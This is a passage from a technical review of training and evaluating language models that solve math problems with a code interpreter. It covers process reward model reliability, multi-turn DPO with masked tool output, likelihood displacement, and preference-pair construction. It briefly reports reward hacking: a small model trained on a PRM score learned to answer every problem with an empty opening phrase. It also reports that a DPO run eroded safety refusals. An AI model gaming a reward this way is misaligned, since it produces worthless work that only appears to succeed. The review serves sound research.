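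*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) reports interventions of this kind with image tools, across six models and five benchmarks. The interventions targeted when models call tools, whole trajectories and single steps. Some models called a tool without using what it returned, while others used the result but planned their calls badly. Counting tool calls is not enough to distinguish these faults, which probably need different remedies.

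### How far to trust the process reward model

The PRM scores seem to rank the models almost in reverse order of performance. GPT-5 solves the most problems and, without the tool, omits the fewest reference steps, but it has the lowest PRM accuracy, while GPT-4.1-mini has the highest. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues cite earlier findings that PRMs score fluent reasoning as if it were correct and perform poorly on the long, self-correcting solutions of stronger models.

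Solution length alone could produce much of this. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, and fails any solution with a rejected step. It would then pass 82% of sound solutions with 20 steps and 55% of those with 60. The stronger models also solve harder problems, on which the PRM is less reliable.

Results on *ProcessBench* (2024) provide direct evidence for that last point. This benchmark, from the developers of the PRM used here, tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step in a written solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and flawless solutions. According to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), this PRM scores 68.2 on grade-school problems but only 44.3 on problems from Omni-Math, PyMath's main source. Another Qwen PRM of the same size does better on the Omni-Math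 problems, scoring 66.3.

A PRM might still be useful for comparing two versions of one model, as long as its mistakes affect both equally. To test this, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues took problems on which the PRM had passed both versions' solutions, removed some steps at random from each solution, and scored them again. The PRM's verdicts on the two shortened solutions agreed in 89% of cases when they removed 5% of the steps, 86% when they removed 10%, and 81% when they removed 20%. The researchers conclude that the comparison is reasonably stable.

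However, the PRM's two verdicts agree whether it still passes both shortened solutions or now rejects both. If the verdicts were independent, agreement would be about 81% if the PRM passed roughly nine in ten of the shortened solutions, and the same if it rejected nine in ten. A PRM that ignored missing steps entirely would agree with itself every time, so high agreement could be a sign of the same weakness that makes PRMs bad at detecting myopia. It would be more useful to know how often the PRM's verdict changed after a fifth of the argument was removed.

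Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested the other Qwen PRM more severely. On a scale from 0 to 1, rewording a solution, which should not affect its score, changed it by only 0.01 on average. Adding a false assumption lowered the score by 0.78 on average, although some solutions with false assumptions kept high scores. Removing the question and leaving only the solution lowered the score by just 0.07. A grader whose scores depend so little on the question is unlikely to penalise a solution for lacking the proof of completeness that "determine all the sets" calls for.

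They then trained a small model with this PRM's score as its only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no wrong step. This shows how a score based on the worst step can reward leaving steps out. The case is extreme, since Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use their PRM only to grade correct solutions and never train a model to maximise its score.

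Code makes the PRM's task even less familiar. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a correct tool call and a plausible wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. Many general PRMs, trained on mathematics or web navigation, struggled to exceed 55%. PRMs the team trained specifically on tool use did much better. A shift in PRM accuracy when a model gains an interpreter could therefore come partly from the change in format. This may be true of Claude in particular, which ran code on nearly every problem and filled its solution about overdetermined sets with remarks about debugging.

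A natural improvement would be a PRM built for solutions with code. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains one on scientific problems. For each step that uses a tool, the training labels cover the choice of tool, how the model called it, and whether the model interpreted and used the result correctly. A step also had to lead to the known answer often enough when a model continued from it. The search in the six-integers problem would easily pass that test. Only the separate judgement about how the model used the output could catch the missing bound, and only if the judge took "correct use" to include not claiming more than the output proves.

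### GPT-5 as the judge

GPT-5 marks its own solutions, but both solutions in a comparison come from the same model, so a preference for its own style should not favour either version. A preference for prose over code, or for longer answers, could still favour one version. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) reports that tool calls may shorten a model's reasoning on mathematical tasks without improving the final answer, so the two versions may well differ in length.

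GPT-5 also selected the PyMath problems, graded the answers for correctness, counted the missing steps and classified the errors. If it is biased towards a particular kind of solution, that bias will affect all of these results, so agreement between the win rate and the miss rate is weaker confirmation than it would be with independent judges.

How well GPT-5 handles the code itself is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues found that a smaller version, GPT-5-mini, judged ordinary reasoning steps reasonably well but did much worse on steps that called a tool. But when Li and colleagues used GPT-5 with two other models to check their labels, the results agreed with human judgement in 96 of 100 sampled cases. Neither study asked a model to decide whether a proof had a gap. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues checked for gaps by hand, but only in solutions that had already failed several automatic tests. Mathematicians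 could settle how reliable the win rate is by comparing a random sample of solution pairs without knowing the judge's verdicts. A few hundred pairs would probably be enough.

### Evidence from newer models

With newer models, the gain in accuracy can be much larger than on PyMath when the problems suit code. *MathConstraint* (2026) uses 329 automatically generated combinatorial problems, on which a Python tool raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 66.9% to 80.9% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's from 18.5% to 70.5%. Simple brute-force loops made up 60% of Sonnet's tool calls. Anyone can check an arrangement that such a loop finds, so using one is not in itself a sign of myopia.

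*DecoyCount* (2026) comes closer to measuring reasoning separately from accuracy, though its problems involve counting things in images. Each question has a neutral form and a form with a cue that points out a visual trap. The difference in accuracy between the two forms indicates how much a model loses by failing to notice the trap itself. With a code interpreter, GPT-6 improved from 27.3% to 35.7% on the neutral questions and from 46.7% to 57.7% on the cued ones, so the difference grew by 2.6 points. The tool made the model more accurate but no better at recognising what the question required. *DecoyCount* cautions that this does not show that computation harms reasoning, because the interpreter also made the model's reasoning longer and spread it over several turns. The same caution applies to the PyMath results, where access to the interpreter may also have changed the length and form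 of the solutions that GPT-5 and the PRM graded.

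## The training objective when a solution contains code output

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO for replies that a model writes entirely by itself. Xiong and colleagues derived a loss (the number that training minimises) for whole trajectories that looks almost the same as DPO's. Their derivation shows why the interpreter's text should stay out of the loss and when the method stops being correct.

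### From a comparison to a loss

Suppose that every solution y to a problem has a hidden reward r(y), a number for how good it is. A judge who compares two solutions will usually, but not always, prefer the one with the higher reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, makes the probability depend only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

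Two solutions with equal rewards each win half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the solution with the higher reward wins 73% of the time, and if they differ by 4, it wins 98%.

The derivation also needs a statement of what training should achieve, which Rafailov and colleagues took from earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model writes y, and π₀(y) for the probability that the reference model, the frozen copy, writes it. The aim is to make

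average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

as large as possible. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over solutions that the trained model writes (all logarithms here are natural). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, so β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

This trade-off has an exact best answer:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, rearrange it as

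r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

and substitute that expression for the reward in the aim. The aim becomes β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). Its first part does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to make π equal to π*.

In the six-integers problem, suppose the reference model writes a full proof 20% of the time, a bare search 50% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time, and that a proof has a reward of 1 and the others 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the proofs' share by e², about 7.4, and dividing by Z then gives 65% proofs, 22% bare searches and 13% wrong answers. With β = 0.1, more than 99.9% would be proofs.

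The formula cannot be applied directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. But the two solutions in a comparison answer the same problem, so they have the same Z, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In the example, β log(π*/π₀) is 0.59 for the proof and −0.41 for the search. The difference is 1.0, which equals the difference in their rewards.

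The trainer can therefore do without a separate reward model. Putting π in place of π*, training looks for the model that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a chosen solution y⁺ and a rejected solution y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ).

The expression inside σ is called the margin. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the log-ratio to 1.2 for the chosen solution, making it 3.3 times as likely as before, and lowers it to −0.8 for the rejected one, making it less than half as likely. With β = 0.5, the margin is 0.5 × (1.2 + 0.8) = 1.0 and the loss is 0.313.

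Each update raises the chosen solution's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of σ(−margin). The weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.27 at a margin of 1.0, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly affect the update less. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

### Solutions with several turns

In Xiong and colleagues' notation, the model at turn h reads everything so far, the state sₕ, and writes an action aₕ, usually some reasoning and a program. The interpreter's output is the observation oₕ. On the six-integers problem, a₁ is the opening remark and the search program, o₁ is the text `[1, 2, 6]`, and a₂ is the bound and the final answer. Their models could take up to six turns. The aim is the same as before, except that the penalty is now a sum of KL divergences, one for each turn. (Xiong and colleagues write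 η where this derivation has β.)

They solve the problem from the end. At the last turn nothing more will happen, so the earlier formula applies with the state held fixed. It gives the best final action and also a value, V(s), for each state the model might be in: the reward it can expect from there, less the penalty for moving away from the reference model. One turn earlier, a program is worth the average value of the states that its output might lead to. The earlier formula applies again, with that average in place of the reward. Working back to the first turn and adding the equations together gives

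reward = β · S + V(s₁) + C.

Here S is the sum of log[π(aₕ|sₕ)/π₀(aₕ|sₕ)] over all the turns, and it involves only text that the model wrote. V(s₁) depends only on the problem, so it cancels in a comparison just as Z did. The leftover term is

C = the sum, over all calls to the tool, of V(sₕ₊₁) − E[V(sₕ₊₁)],

where E means the average over everything the tool might have returned. C measures luck, since it is positive if the outputs turned out more helpful than one could have expected before running the code. The six-integers program prints `[1, 2, 6]` every time. When code can have only one output, the average value is the same as the actual value, and C is zero.

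The loss for a pair of trajectories, multi-turn DPO or M-DPO, is then

L = −log σ(β · S⁺ − β · S⁻),

with S⁺ for the chosen trajectory and S⁻ for the rejected one. The printed equation has the two terms the other way round, and minimising it as written would make the rejected solutions more likely. This must be a slip in the notation, because the trained models improved and a gradient formula later in the paper has the right sign. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, print a trajectory loss in the standard order.

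Truong and colleagues derive the same loss by a shorter route. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the tool's probabilities for its outputs. The tool behaves the same way whichever model calls it, so its probabilities cancel when π is divided by π₀. This derivation gives the right formula but does not show that C must be zero. When outputs are random, the ideal distribution π* would make lucky outputs more common, but training the model cannot change the tool's probabilities.

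In practice, M-DPO requires only the mask used in SFT, which excludes code outputs from the loss. The outputs still affect training because the model reads them before writing its next action. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, likewise keeps returned rows visible to the model but excludes them from the loss, so training does not push the model to memorise them.

S⁺ covers every word the model wrote in the chosen trajectory, and all of those words share one label, so the mask does not separate good reasoning from bad within the model's own text. If the chosen solution is a bare search that happened to reach the right answer, training makes the bare search more likely. Truong and colleagues describe this as coarse supervision and propose matching similar states in the two trajectories and comparing the actions taken in them. Their labels for whole trajectories still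 depend mainly on the final answer.

The same derivation works for unpaired solutions. KTO, an existing method for chat models, trains on replies individually labelled as desirable or undesirable. Xiong and colleagues' multi-turn version, M-KTO, uses S as its measure of a trajectory. With the usual scaling, the loss is 1 − σ(β(S − z₀)) for a desirable trajectory and 1 − σ(β(z₀ − S)) for an undesirable one. The baseline z₀ is the average KL divergence between the trained and reference models, so a good solution has to become more likely by more than the model's general drift. M-KTO could in principle learn from a problem on which every attempt failed, whereas M-DPO could not because it needs a pair. Xiong and colleagues did not use M-KTO this way, since they drew one right and one wrong solution per problem for both methods.

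### When the same code can print different things

Suppose a program tests random numbers to look for a counterexample and finds one half the time. The model's position is worth 0.9 if the program finds one and 0.3 if it doesn't, so the average before running it is 0.6. Now take two attempts that contain this same program, where only the first finds a counterexample. C is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 for the first attempt and 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 for the second. M-DPO leaves C out, so it attributes this 0.6 difference in reward to the model's text, when it came from the random numbers.

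Fixing the random seed removes this randomness. Time limits are harder to control because a program that finishes on an idle machine may time out on a busy one. With web access, the same request can return different pages on different days.

Even a mathematics sandbox may not be fully predictable. In Xiong and colleagues' set-up, each tool call reruns all the earlier code and returns only the newest output. If the first program draws a random sample and prints its average, the second program will use a new sample that no longer matches the average the model received earlier. Slow code also reruns at every call, which makes a timeout more likely if there is a time limit. They found that the Python environment, the numerical precision and even the choice of virtual machine could change evaluation results, though only slightly compared with the gains from training.

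Randomness matters only if it changes what the model can achieve next. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) notes that tool outputs often contain IDs and random strings, but a random ID rarely makes a problem easier or harder, so the state's value stays the same and C stays near zero. Xiong and colleagues also prove that, with at least 90% probability, C is no larger than four times the square root of the summed variances of these values. It therefore seems reasonable to assume that C is zero for most mathematical code, but much less so for an agent that searches the web.

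When a tool's output is random, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate the values and using it to correct the margin, but they leave this to future work. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) instead changes the penalty to constrain how often the agent visits each state-action pair. This is meant to guide the agent back towards an expert's path after it reaches unfamiliar states.

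Another option is to compare single steps. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds preference pairs from records of branching searches in which some branches succeed and others fail. Each pair contains two possible next steps from the same point. All earlier tool outputs are in the shared prompt, so the compared steps contain none. Luck can still affect the labels if a sensible step failed only because a tool returned an error.

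### What happens without the mask

Suppose that, in the earlier pair with log-ratios of +1.2 and −0.8, the rejected solution's program printed a useless list of 60 tokens, and training has lowered the model's log-probability for each token by 0.1. Without a mask, these tokens add −6 to the rejected solution's log-ratio. The margin rises from 1.0 to 0.5 × (1.2 + 6.8) = 4.0, and the loss falls from 0.313 to 0.018. The weight on the pair falls from 0.27 to 0.018, so its updates shrink to about a fifteenth. The pair looks learned, although the probabilities of the model's own text have not changed.

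If the same −6 were on the chosen side, the margin would be −2.0 and the loss 2.13. The pair would appear badly misranked, and much of the resulting update would train the model to predict the interpreter's output.

Xiong and colleagues compared masked and unmasked training on four models. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, with the unmasked result before each arrow and the masked result after it.

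| Model | DPO, GSM8K | DPO, MATH | KTO, GSM8K | KTO, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 81.7 → 83.9 | 48.9 → 51.2 | 80.6 → 82.1 | 49.0 → 49.5 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 79.1 → 81.5 | 48.9 → 50.1 | 80.2 → 81.6 | 48.6 → 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 79.8 → 82.3 | 45.1 → 47.5 | 81.3 → 81.7 | 46.3 → 46.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 85.2 → 86.3 | 53.1 → 54.5 | 85.4 → 86.1 | 52.9 → 54.5 |

Masking did better in all 16 comparisons, by about 2 points on average with DPO and about 1 point with KTO. Any one of these gaps could be partly chance, since GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems and the table gives a single score for each setting. Sixteen gaps in the same direction are much harder to explain by chance, even though the comparisons share test problems. M-KTO also comes close to M-DPO, trailing by 1.8 and 1.7 points for Gemma-1.1 and scoring within a point of it for the other three models.

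Leaving out the mask hurts training, though unmasked training still improved every model. Xiong and colleagues attribute the harm to badly written code that produces long, strange outputs, which the model then has to learn to predict. Omitting the mask is an easy mistake to make. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, recommends building the mask piece by piece along with the trajectory and having the program check that the mask is as long as the text and leaves some tokens to learn from.

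Two studies from 2026 suggest that learning to predict tool output can be useful. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned Qwen models on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, with and without the terminal's output in the SFT loss. The two versions scored about the same on a benchmark of terminal tasks before reinforcement learning. After both went through the same reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict output solved 7.2% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 5.6% for the model trained on actions alone. At 8 billion parameters, the model that had learned to predict output did slightly worse at the first attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Fine-tuning on actions alone also made the model worse at predicting terminal output than it had been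 before.

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) added a loss for predicting terminal output to reinforcement learning. On the same benchmark, first-attempt success rose from 2.7% to 5.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.2% to 10.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model. The gain almost disappeared for a model that had already been trained to imitate expert sessions (7.6% to 7.9%). The extra loss needed a small weight. *ECHO* used 0.05, and at 0.2 some runs collapsed into issuing commands whose output was predictable but useless.

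These findings do not contradict Xiong and colleagues, because the losses differ. Zhang and colleagues and Shrivastava and colleagues always train the model to predict the tool's real output. Unmasked DPO does this only for chosen solutions. For rejected ones it makes the real output less likely, so the model learns to predict something other than what its failed programs print. A separate prediction loss alongside M-DPO might help, but both studies used reinforcement learning on terminal tasks, not preference pairs in mathematics.

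### How tightly to hold the model to its reference

β multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios, so a smaller β lets the model move further before the loss is satisfied. To reach a margin of 1.0, S⁺ − S⁻ has to be 2 when β is 0.5, 10 when β is 0.1 and 100 when β is 0.01.

Xiong and colleagues tested these three values on Gemma-1.1 7B. They trained it in three rounds, collecting new solutions from the latest models before each round. They normally replaced the reference model with the newest model each time, but also ran a version that kept the same reference model throughout.

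| Setting | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01, reference updated | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| β = 0.1, reference updated | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| β = 0.5, reference updated | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| β = 0.1, reference fixed | 79.9 | 48.0 |

The middle value of β gave the best results. In the first round, a smaller β gave a larger improvement, as earlier work on chat models had found. But the model trained with β = 0.01 soon began to write solutions that were too similar, and because the next round used these solutions, its later gains were smaller. With β = 0.5, the model improved less in each round.

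Updating the reference model added 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH, more than masking did for the same model. A fixed reference means the penalty keeps the model near its starting point throughout training. Updating the reference each round limits only how far the model moves in that round, so over several rounds it can move almost as far as it needs to raise its reward. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this works because the reward in mathematics is more accurate than in chat, where a model can learn to write replies that only look good.

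However, the reward in these experiments depends only on the final answer, so a looser constraint on the model could improve accuracy while the arguments get worse. Xiong and colleagues did not measure the quality of the arguments. They note that a stronger penalty is known to reduce forgetting on other kinds of task, so a fixed reference might be better for a model that has to do more than mathematics.

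### Why a chosen solution can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected solutions. When β is 0.5, log-ratios of +1.2 and −0.8 give a margin of 1.0, and so do −3.0 and −5.0. The loss is 0.313 in both cases, even though in the second the model has become 20 times less likely to write the chosen solution.

This happens often in practice. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports a run on a small chat model in which the log-probability of rejected replies fell by 26.35 on average and that of chosen replies fell by 11.90. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to some other text. They call it benign if that text is as good as the chosen reply, and catastrophic if it is much worse. For a mathematics model, a shift towards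 a correct proof in different words would be benign, but a shift towards a wrong argument would not.

Razin and colleagues produced catastrophic likelihood displacement with a single prompt and one-word replies. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B on pairs in which the chosen reply refused an unsafe request, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

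Razin and colleagues' explanation is that the two replies were too similar. A model represents similar texts in similar ways, so an update that makes the rejected reply less likely also tends to make the chosen one less likely. The most common advice for building informative preference pairs is to make the two solutions differ only in the respect that matters, which may well produce the kind of pair they warn about. The problem would come from similar text after the two solutions diverge. An identical opening would not cause it, because the same words in the same context contribute equally to both sides of the comparison and cancel.

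A second cause is that the rejected solution can dominate the update. The gradient of log π(y) is the gradient of π(y) divided by π(y), so it can become very large when π(y) is tiny. Xiong and colleagues argue that once the rejected solution is much less likely than the chosen one, training mostly consists of unlearning the rejected one. Other researchers have found that the probability taken from the rejected solution tends to move to the output that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes this effect to the updates that lower the rejected solution's probability, which grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

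Pairs can also interfere with one another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one update on a single pair made its chosen reply more likely, but that updates from many pairs also affected related replies and could make a chosen reply less likely. Interference can't be the only cause of this drop, since Razin and colleagues produced it with just one prompt.

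*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument by some researchers that the likelihood of the chosen solutions must fall. For solutions sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio over right and wrong samples together equals −KL(π₀‖π), which is never positive. If three quarters of the samples are right, the average right solution can gain at most a third of what the average wrong one loses. The argument applies to the chosen solutions only if they are typical of what the reference model writes, which is roughly true when SFT has just trained it to imitate them.

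Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the penalty. They prove that DPO's loss also corresponds to a different objective, in which the penalty applies only to solutions in the training data. If some solution outside the data has a reward at least as high as those in it, the best model for this second objective gives every solution in the data, including the chosen ones, at most 37% (1/e) of its original probability. Their alternative loss in effect raises β for a solution as its probability falls, and it performed about as well as DPO on a summarisation task.

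Xiong and colleagues found that successful training depended on the learning rate. At 10⁻⁶, the model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps. At 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 4 × 10⁻⁷, with solutions sampled from recent versions of the model itself, accuracy improved. Their explanation is that a model's own solutions, right or wrong, start out fairly likely, so at first the update is not dominated by either raising the probability of right solutions or lowering that of wrong ones, and a low learning rate preserves this balance.

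The problem also occurs in reinforcement learning. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that correct responses became less likely as models learned to use a search tool, and that the decline could speed up until training collapsed.

### Adding a likelihood term

One remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen solution, −log π(y⁺), which directly penalises a fall in that solution's probability. Xiong and colleagues tried this on two versions of Gemma-1.1 7B. One had been through three passes of SFT on about 510,000 worked solutions, and the other had been through only 100 steps, enough to learn to call Python.

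| Starting model | Training | Without the term (GSM8K / MATH) | With the term (GSM8K / MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well fine-tuned | Three rounds | 83.9 / 51.2 | 81.7 / 49.5 |
| Barely fine-tuned | One round | 57.8 / 27.9 | 61.0 / 30.1 |

The barely fine-tuned model still had a lot to learn from imitating correct solutions, which is what the added term trains a model to do. The other model had already done plenty of imitation. Xiong and colleagues think the term made its solutions even more alike, leaving less variety for later rounds to learn from. Consistent with this, the best model trained with the term came from the second round. The comparison is not quite clean, because the term helped the barely fine-tuned model after one round and hurt the other after three. If the harm builds up over rounds, the term might eventually have hurt the barely fine-tuned model too.

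The term kept the likelihood of the chosen solutions higher, as intended. Partway through the third round, their average log-probability was −126 with the term and −166 without it, while the average for rejected solutions was −222 with it and −350 without it. But the model trained without the term was more accurate. A higher likelihood for the chosen solutions is therefore not a good sign in itself, at least after thorough SFT. It would be more useful to know where the lost probability went, for example to other correct solutions or to worse ones.

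Even when a likelihood term keeps the chosen solution from becoming less likely, the model may learn mainly what to avoid. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training with such a term left the implied reward of chosen replies between −0.07 and +0.05, while that of rejected replies fell to −14.2. Almost all of the margin between them came from making the rejected replies less likely. The paper also cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original once the researcher corrected for the number of tests, which is a reason to be cautious about new remedies.

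Razin and colleagues removed the training pairs whose two replies had the most similar internal representations in the model. In their refusal experiment, this prevented the damage more effectively than adding a likelihood term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes likelihood displacement as a critical problem and lists this filter among the known ways to reduce it.

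The filter may be a poor fit for teaching reasoning, though. On the six-integers problem, the most instructive pair might be two solutions with the same program and answer, where only the chosen one includes the bound n ≤ 6. If the model represents these solutions almost identically, the filter would discard the pair.

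## Pairs of correct and incorrect solutions

When a problem has a known answer, the easiest way to label the pairs for M-DPO is to check the final answers, because nobody has to read the solutions. Xiong and colleagues built all their pairs this way. Other researchers kept the answer check but compared single steps, or added estimated scores to also rank two correct solutions.

### From problems to pairs

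The models first learned to solve problems with Python by imitating 510,000 example solutions. These came from OpenMathInstruct, a public dataset in which the open-weight model Mixtral used code to solve the GSM8K and MATH training problems. Xiong and colleagues kept at most 50 solutions per problem and removed near-duplicates.

Preference training needed more than the roughly 15,000 problems in the two training sets. The team took 60,000 variations from existing collections, including rewordings, new problems composed by models, and "backward" questions, which supply the answer and ask for one of the original numbers. They split these into three separate sets, one for each round of training. A round had five steps:

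1. **Sampling.** Two versions of the model attempt each problem 30 times in total. The current version makes 20 attempts and the version from the previous round makes 10. In the first round, a version with only one pass of SFT makes the 10.
2. **Sorting.** A program divides the attempts into right and wrong by their final answers.
3. **Filtering.** The program discards any right attempt in which the last piece of code returned an error and the model ignored it. It also discards attempts longer than 2,048 tokens.
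4. **Pairing.** For each problem, it picks one right attempt at random as the chosen solution and one wrong attempt as the rejected one.
5. **Training.** The model trains on the pairs with M-DPO, with tool outputs masked, and then goes into the next round.

Each round produced 15,000 to 20,000 pairs. A problem gives no pair if every attempt at it fails, or if every attempt succeeds.

The error filter is there because the models sometimes memorised an answer and stated it regardless of their reasoning. This is a particular risk because the 60,000 problems are variations on ones the models had already seen in SFT. If a program for the six-integers problem crashes and the model still gives the three correct sets, the sets can't have come from the program, so the filter removes the attempt.

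The filter does not catch tool-induced myopia, which by definition involves code that ran properly. A solution that searches up to n = 1,000, prints `[1, 2, 6]` and stops would pass the filter and could become the chosen solution. The filter also deletes the attempts it catches instead of using them as rejected solutions, even though a solution that ignores a crash seems a good example of what to avoid.

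### Results on four models

Xiong and colleagues compared M-DPO with rejection sampling, which also generates many attempts but keeps only the correct ones and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved after SFT alone, after SFT and rejection sampling, and after SFT and M-DPO.

| Model | GSM8K: SFT | Rejection sampling | M-DPO | MATH: SFT | Rejection sampling | M-DPO |
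|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 | 79.2 | 83.9 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 42.7 | 43.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 | 84.2 | 86.3 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 54.5 |

M-DPO added 4.3 points on average, and rejection sampling added about 1.4. M-DPO brought the 7-billion-parameter Gemma-1.1 level with a 70-billion-parameter CodeLLaMA model, fine-tuned by other researchers on OpenMathInstruct, that scored 84.6% on GSM8K and 50.7% on MATH.

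The obvious explanation is that M-DPO also learns from the wrong attempts. Masking can't account for the difference, because even unmasked DPO beat rejection sampling in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other. But rejection sampling was at a disadvantage because the SFT data was already a large collection of solutions filtered for right answers, so there was less to gain from imitating more of them. Xiong and colleagues make this point and limit their claim to what wrong attempts add after that kind of training.

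### Rounds, attempts and variety

For Gemma-1.1, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9% over the three rounds. On MATH it rose from 46.1% to 49.1%, 49.7% and 51.2%. The first round gave about 60% of the total gain on each benchmark. Xiong and colleagues attribute the later gains to exploration, since each improved model produces new solutions to learn from. But each round also introduced about 20,000 new problems, which could have helped by themselves. A single round on all 60,000 problems would help separate the two effects.

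They also varied the number of attempts per problem. In the table, "Covered" is the share of first-round problems for which the attempts included at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

| Attempts per problem | Problems covered | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| 12 | 83% | 83.5 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 92.5% | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Increasing the number of attempts from 6 to 12 clearly helped, but going on to 30 took two and a half times as much sampling and gained only 0.4 points on GSM8K, about five test problems, and nothing on MATH. The problems that need more than 12 attempts are mostly ones the model rarely solves. A single right answer in 30 attempts is also more likely to be lucky, so the extra pairs may be lower in quality as well as fewer.

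The share of correct attempts rose from 47% in the first round to 76% in the last, leaving fewer wrong ones, and the solutions grew more alike, so a third of the attempts were taken from the previous version of the model. When the current version made all 30 attempts, the final model scored 83.1% on GSM8K and 49.5% on MATH, compared with 83.9% and 51.2% with the mixture, and its MATH score did not improve in the third round. The difference on GSM8K is well within sampling error, but the one on MATH is harder to explain that way. Xiong and colleagues attribute the mixture's better results to its more varied samples. The older, weaker model also makes different mistakes, which gives the current one more to learn from on problems it now usually gets right.

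### Better odds on the same problems

All the scores so far are for one attempt per problem. Xiong and colleagues also measured pass@n, the share of problems for which at least one of n attempts gives the right answer. M-DPO improved pass@n only when n was fairly small. Beyond about 16 attempts, models with and without preference training performed similarly on both benchmarks.

Training can improve pass@1 substantially while barely changing pass@n at large n. Suppose it raises a model's chance of solving some problem from 20% to 50%. With one attempt, that is a gain of 30 points. With 16 independent attempts, the untrained model already succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%, so training can add at most 3 points. If the model can't solve a problem before or after training, more attempts don't help. Pass@n at large n therefore depends mainly on how many problems the model can solve at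 all, and M-DPO did not seem to increase that number.

The way the pairs are made supports the same conclusion. Each pair needs a correct solution, so the hardest problems, which the model fails in all 30 attempts, never enter preference training. The model could still learn a technique on one problem and use it on a harder one, but the pass@n results show little evidence of this.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that M-DPO draws out knowledge from earlier training rather than adding any. Their other tests fit this conclusion. Gemma-1.1 finished at 46.7% on MATH when it started from one pass of SFT, 49.8% from two and 51.2% from three. A version with only 100 steps of SFT rose from 50.8% to 57.8% on GSM8K in one round of M-DPO, still far below the 77.5% that full SFT reached without any preference training.

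The improvement is still useful because most users ask a question once and want the first answer to be right. But someone who can check answers automatically could do about as well by sampling the SFT model 16 times.

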